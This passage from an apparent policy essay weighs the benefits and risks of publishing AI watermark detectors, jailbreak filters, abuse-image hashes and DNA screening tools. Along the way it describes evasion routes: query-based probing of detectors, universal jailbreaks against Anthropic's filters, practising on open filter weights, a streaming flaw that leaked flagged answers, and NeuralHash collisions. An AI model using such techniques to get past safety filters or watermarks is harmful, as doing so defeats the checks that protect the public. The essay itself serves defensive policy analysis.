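Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide. It has opened its checker in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and plans to widen access. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to this family of watermarks, told EUobserver that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

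In November 2025, TikTok announced invisible watermarks that only it can read, saying this makes them harder for others to remove. The watermarks can help TikTok label videos on its own service, but a newsroom that receives one of those videos elsewhere can't use them to check it.

Claude's watermark is a rare case of people seeking to evade a watermark before outsiders could check for it. Nemecek and colleagues report that within a week of the announcement, a free tool advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. With a public checker, the tool's users could have found out whether it worked, and its developer could have improved it. Withholding the checker kept this information from evaders, but also from anyone who wanted to test Anthropic's assurances.

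Nemecek and colleagues consider that second drawback too serious to accept. They want companies to disclose how they configure their watermarks, and argue that this would not make the watermarks easier to remove because successful attacks don't use those details. They also want a checker that reports its score, which is riskier because an attacker can learn more from a score than from a verdict. One compromise they mention is to give scores only to accredited parties.

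### California's free detection tool

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) leaves large providers of image, video and audio generators little choice about whether to release a detector. The act began as SB 942 in 2024, and AB 853 amended it a year later. It covers any provider whose publicly accessible system has more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must offer a free tool that lets people assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an item, and that shows any provenance data about the system that it finds in the item. The requirement does not cover text.

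AB 853 delayed the law's start date from January to August 2, 2026, though a California State Senate page gives August 1. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that from that date, providers must also put a hidden disclosure in their output and give users the option of a visible one. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private individuals cannot sue. Duties for large online platforms, sites that host generators, and makers of recording devices take effect in 2027 and 2028.

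The Act requires the tool to work through a programming interface as well as a website. This would help a newsroom check hundreds of files, but it would equally help someone automate a search for a version that evades detection. Providers may place reasonable limits on access to address demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their generative AI system. A provider could probably cap queries when someone is overloading the service. But because the wording refers to the generator, it is less clear that a threat to the watermark alone would justify restricting access.

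OpenAI announced automated access on July 31, which closely fits the law's timing. The public checkers from OpenAI and Google suggest that major providers are at least trying to meet the Act's requirements for images. That these checkers exist doesn't show how often they find the marks, or whether smaller providers have done the same.

### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which also covers text, requires providers to mark their generators' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but a later regulation gave systems already on the market until December 2. This extension applied to most of the chatbots and image generators people were using that summer. Ball objects that even when a provider fully complies, someone who receives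 a marked picture in a group chat can still learn nothing from the mark.

A voluntary code of practice provides much of the detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

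The code's drafters considered the detection dilemma and still chose openness as the default. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, reports that signatories are to offer the public free detection and are encouraged to use open specifications. As an exception, a company may restrict its checker for free-form text to verified users with a serious need. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations follows this exception, and OpenAI's application process resembles it.

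Nemecek and colleagues point out that the signatories have no shared interface for checking text, and each company that watermarks uses its own scheme and keys. A teacher who suspects an essay is AI-written would have to check with every company separately, and the companies might not let her. Separate keys do limit the damage from an attack, because learning to forge one company's watermark doesn't reveal another's.

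### Mandatory access and the evidence on evasion

The EU's exception makes more sense as protection against false accusations than as a way to prevent watermark removal. It permits secrecy for text, where forgers need a checker least because they can remove the mark by rewriting, but expects openness for images, where a checker's verdicts are probably more useful to them. If a public text checker wrongly flagged a student's essay, she could have great difficulty proving that she wrote it, and anyone who could forge the mark could cause such accusations on purpose.

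Neither set of rules requires a company to release its watermark key. A provider can run the checker on its own servers, return only a verdict, and watch for accounts that submit thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture. Forgers could still query the checker, but the number of queries needed in older attacks suggests that the limit on queries matters more than whether the tool is public. If people could download the checker, the provider could not limit their queries.

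Those most able to mount such an attack, such as state laboratories, have the least need to because they can run an open generator that adds no watermark. They therefore gain little from a public checker for Google's or OpenAI's images. The checkers are more likely to catch people who post images straight from a popular app, few of whom will spend days probing a watermark. Mandatory public access therefore seems to add little evasion at present. It could add more if the best generators remain closed and watermarked while open ones fall behind, because determined forgers would then have a reason to attack the watermarks and could share their method as a simple tool.

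There are still few measurements of how much public access to watermark detectors helps attackers. NIST lists an image watermark challenge among its 2026 contests and says it will evaluate how well entrants embed and detect marks. Those tasks don't include removing or forging marks, so the contest won't measure the effect of public access unless the evaluation plan adds attackers who can query the detectors.

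## What this implies for publishing other safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that screens requests or content for harm. Some block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Others detect images of child abuse or orders for dangerous DNA. Their developers also have to decide what to publish, but the evidence on deepfake detectors applies only partly to these classifiers, mainly because many of them run inside a service that one company controls.

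### Detectors and jailbreak filters compared

| | Public media detector | Jailbreak filter inside a company's service |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker see the verdict at once? | Yes | Yes, when the service refuses |
| Can the defender watch attempts and ban accounts? | Not when people use downloaded copies | Yes |
| Can the defender replace it quickly? | Only on its own servers | Yes |
| Is one miss enough for harm? | Often for fraud, less often for propaganda | Sometimes, but complex tasks take many answers |
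| Who loses if it stays closed? | Newsrooms, courts and civil society groups | Smaller developers and outside researchers |

Jailbreakers learn from refusals as quickly as forgers learn from a detector's verdicts. But a forger can judge a fake by looking at it, while someone asking for instructions they couldn't have written can't easily tell whether the answer is right. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) makes this point about a public demonstration of a filter against chemical weapons questions. A grading program told participants whether the answers they had extracted were detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

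The demonstration also gives some idea of how well a filter holds up when a company doesn't ban accounts or update the filter. Over a week in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic deliberately left the filter unchanged. It notes that in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filter, and update the filter if they had found a weakness. The demonstration doesn't show how much longer the filter would have lasted with those measures.

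A company that publishes its filter's weights loses much of this advantage, because attackers can then practise against the filter in private. They still have to get the model behind it to answer, and they usually can't download that model. In 2025, getting the model to answer was easier than getting past the filter. In Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude without the filter and 4.4% with it. If newer models are better at refusing on their own, an attacker gains less from practising on the filter alone.

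A missed jailbreak is harder to correct than a missed fake. A platform can run next year's detector on this year's uploads and take down what it finds, but a company can't take back an answer. But one answer may not be enough to do harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's filter, models a dangerous project as a series of steps, each of which needs its own answer. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but with a universal jailbreak they aren't, because a strategy that works on one question will probably work on the next. Anthropic therefore concentrates on stopping universal jailbreaks.

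The case for publishing is weaker for a company's own jailbreak filter than for a media detector. A newsroom without a detector has no protection, but a company's filter protects the public from misuse of its service even if nobody outside the company has a copy. Keeping the filter private does hurt developers who need one for their own products and researchers who want to check the company's claims. The company can give developers a different filter and let researchers test the service.

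### Filters with open weights

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024. Both are downloadable language models that label text as safe or harmful. Meta encouraged researchers to adapt Llama Guard to changing needs, while Google presented ShieldGemma as a resource for researchers and for developers who moderate content. Alibaba's Qwen team later published Qwen3Guard, which checks both prompts and responses (Qwen, 2025). Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a small open model that checks more than text.

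These filters protect the operator of a service from its users. They don't restrain someone who runs an open model at home and can leave the filter out. Evasion therefore matters only where somebody else operates the filter.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open filter that receives a written policy from the operator along with each item and reasons about whether the item breaks it. An ordinary classifier never receives the rules behind its training labels. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and change it the next day without retraining anything. OpenAI says it released the model to get feedback from researchers and safety specialists, and to give everyone access to an approach it uses internally.

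ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the release. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST argues that closed systems "concentrate risk" and that shared tools let many more people improve online safety. It also welcomes that the model "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This permanence benefits small platforms, which could otherwise lose a service they depend on. It also helps attackers, because OpenAI can publish a better version but can't recall the old one from platforms that keep using it.

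How much the release exposes OpenAI's own products depends on how similar their filters are to the released model. ROOST calls gpt-oss-safeguard a core component of OpenAI's safety systems and says that OpenAI's products currently use it. OpenAI describes it more narrowly, as an open version of the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. If ROOST is right, attackers have the weights of a filter in active use, but if OpenAI's description is more exact, they have a surrogate. The released and internal models performed about equally well on one of OpenAI's tests, and the internal one did slightly better on another, but models with similar accuracy can still miss different things.

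OpenAI also kept parts of its system private. In fields such as biology, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews. It later published some teen safety policies for use with the open model, but notes that they "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards. Keeping a policy private offers some protection because attackers have to guess the rules, but it is a poor substitute for the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. Anyone can guess roughly what a rule against weapons instructions covers.

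Attacks developed on open filters sometimes work on closed ones too, but success varies widely, and there is little public evidence on the filters that the largest companies now use. At least five open filters are already available, so a sixth probably adds little for an attacker who needs a surrogate for a closed one. Shevlane and Dafoe would object that this reasoning could be used to excuse every new release. A sixth filter could help defenders more than attackers if it covers a language or a type of harm that the others handle badly.

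Open filters may also be weakest against the most serious risks. OpenAI has found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for complex risks. A small developer worried about biological weapons probably has neither the examples nor the experts to label them.

### Publishing the method and keeping the weights

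Anthropic has published a good deal about how it builds its jailbreak filters but has not released their weights. Its staff write a list, called a constitution, of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes sample requests and answers for each topic. Anthropic translates and rewords these samples and trains the filters on the results. Sharma and colleagues print the constitutions but omit certain details "to preserve system security".

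In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to beat a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. The researchers had described the system's architecture to the participants, so the filter held up against people who understood its general design. The test had no comparison group without that description, so it doesn't show how much the description helped.

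The prototype was also far too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. An average over all traffic can still hide a serious nuisance for chemists, since wrongful refusals were, according to Sharma and colleagues, more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

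Outside testers with access to the working service found a fault that nobody could have found from the filter's weights alone. One report described what seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but the cause was the software around the filter, which kept sending text for a short while after the filter had flagged an answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The system first uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together. Over a month of traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation. The previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic in the paper's own comparison, so the refusal rate fell by about a third. Anthropic reports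 an 87% drop, but it measures that from the original's 0.38%, which was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a small sample.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably more robust, but this test alone is not strong evidence of it.

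A search by paid volunteers can also miss what specialists find. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system. Experts outside the programme did, although Cunningham and colleagues say that it took "substantial effort and automated tools". How much a result of zero shows therefore depends on who searched and for how long.

The probe is unusual because publishing its weights would help neither attackers nor defenders much. The weights apply only to the internal activity of one version of Claude, which outsiders cannot read. The training method is far more useful because other developers can apply it to their own models.

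### Matching known images of abuse

For decades, some software that looks for child abuse images has been kept secret and some has been released openly. Much of it reduces each image that investigators have already identified to a short fingerprint, then compares uploads with the list of fingerprints rather than judging what the uploads show.

Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, one of the best-known systems, in 2009. Microsoft licenses it to approved organisations and has never published the algorithm. Facebook released its own algorithm, PDQ, in 2019 so that smaller companies could use it. In both cases, the organisations that hold the lists of fingerprints restrict access to them. Combining a public algorithm with restricted lists is only partly like using a public cipher with a secret key, because anyone with the algorithm can compute fingerprints in private and learn how it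 responds to changes.

Apple tried to keep an algorithm secret while putting it on people's phones. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would use a system called NeuralHash to check photographs for known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Within two weeks a developer had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's operating system, and others soon produced pairs of unrelated images to which it gave the same fingerprint. In principle, someone could have used such a pair to make an innocent picture look like a match, much as a forger could put a company's watermark on a genuine photograph.

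Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that its servers would check any matches with a second, secret algorithm before a person reviewed them. It later abandoned the plan after strong privacy objections, so nobody learned how well the second check would have worked. The extraction still shows that a company that installs a classifier on its customers' devices should assume it has published the weights.

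Identifying new images takes a classifier, because fingerprints can't do it. OpenAI announced one in November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Its model card, a document explaining a model's purpose and performance, covers the classifier's results in testing and live use, performance across demographic groups, and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms had until then relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" whose makers were reluctant to publish such evidence. They argue that the results help platforms use the classifier well and improve it. One of them, Camille François, is ROOST's founding president and so has a stake in the wider case for openness, but this argument concerns test results and doesn't depend on publishing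 weights.

### Antivirus software and spam filters

Antivirus companies have never been able to hide their products from attackers, because anyone can buy a copy and test a malicious program against it at home. They cope by sending out frequent updates and moving some of the analysis to their own servers, where they can see how a file is spreading among customers. An attacker can't reproduce that spread when testing at home.

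SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that dates from 2001, has public rules, so a spammer can check a message against them before sending it. The filter's code can still be public because email providers also consider the sender's record and complaints from recipients, neither of which a spammer can easily imitate in private.

A company with a jailbreak filter can use the same kinds of evidence because it sees each account's history, which a newsroom with one anonymous recording lacks. This suggests that a hosted jailbreak filter could remain more effective after publication than a media detector, if the company also watches how accounts behave. But a company trying to prevent help with biological weapons can tolerate very few misses, whereas email users can tolerate some missed spam. We also can't use these industries to measure how much evasion openness caused, since attackers had copies from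 the start.

### Screening orders of DNA

Companies that make custom DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI design software could produce variants of dangerous proteins that the screening often missed. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, says they then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection.

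The researchers published only after companies had widely adopted the patches. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team worked with its partners in confidence for ten months, just as software researchers keep a flaw quiet until there is a fix. The team then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to release. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint.

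The team chose tiered access. The paper is public, but anyone who wants the more sensitive data or code has to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and state their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The scheme allows material to be declassified when the risk falls and transferred to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. It also has an endowment, so it doesn't have to depend on short-term grants, as the proposed hubs for media detectors would have done.

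This arrangement suits DNA screening better than it would suit media detection. Only a limited number of companies and specialists need the data, and a committee can check who they are, but anyone might need to check a video. The screening companies could also install the patches before publication, whereas the builder of a media detector cannot warn every newsroom and wait for it to update.

The researchers withheld the data but still published later test results. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools on short fragments of redesigned sequences. Two detected the fragments reliably without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. The results confirm that the patches work against current design software, but Wittmann and colleagues expect such screening to fail if future software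 can produce working proteins that barely resemble known ones.

The tools are identified only by number. This makes it harder for a criminal to look for the weakest one, but it also prevents a DNA company from knowing which one to avoid. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* raised a related problem in 2019. Each company kept the details of its screening private, so it was difficult to judge when a system was "good enough". Regular outside tests can help people judge this without exposing the software. NIST began monthly baseline tests of DNA screening in August 2025, with partners including IBBIS.

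### What to publish, part by part

A company that runs a filter only in its own service has good reason to keep the weights private. Publishing them would let attackers test their methods without the company seeing, and most of the people the filter protects would gain nothing. The company can still release a separate filter for others, preferably with a different design and different training data. In the image experiments by Eddoubi and colleagues, attacks barely transferred between some designs, although that may not hold for language models. The case for release is stronger when other people have to run the classifier themselves, especially if their data are too sensitive to send to someone else's server.

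A safety classifier's method is usually worth publishing. Other developers can use it to build their own protection, and Anthropic's filter withstood a long test by people who knew its architecture. Publication is riskier when the method is nearly the whole classifier, as with image fingerprints or the simplest reconstruction-based detectors. It is also riskier when it reveals a flaw that defenders haven't fixed. In that case, a delay like the DNA researchers' makes sense, as long as somebody is working on a fix.

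Training data need the most caution, because the examples can do harm by themselves. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in most countries. A collection of successful jailbreaks contains working attacks and the answers they produced, and a set of redesigned toxins could be dangerous even if no screening software existed. The data would also help an attacker rebuild the classifier. Developers can instead publish the classifier's rules, as Anthropic did with its constitutions, and let others generate their own examples. Where researchers need the originals, a scheme that vets applicants, such as the one at IBBIS, is a better model than open release. Harmless examples are easier to share, provided they don't contain users' private conversations.

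Knowing a classifier's threshold helps an attacker who has the weights, because it shows exactly how far a score has to fall, but it is of little use to one who can't see the scores. Developers of open classifiers should therefore suggest a starting threshold, because users need one, and encourage operators to set their own and keep it private. Developers of closed classifiers can disclose the error rate at which they set the threshold without disclosing the threshold itself. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report setting several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

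The case for publication is strongest for test results, which are useful even when everything else stays secret. They should include wrongful refusals as well as misses, separate figures for the groups and subjects most affected, and enough about the testers to show how hard they tried. Developers can withhold successful attacks until they have fixed the weakness. They should be more reluctant to withhold a bad overall score, because an attacker can often discover a weak filter by trying it, while a customer who has only the developer's word may keep relying on it.
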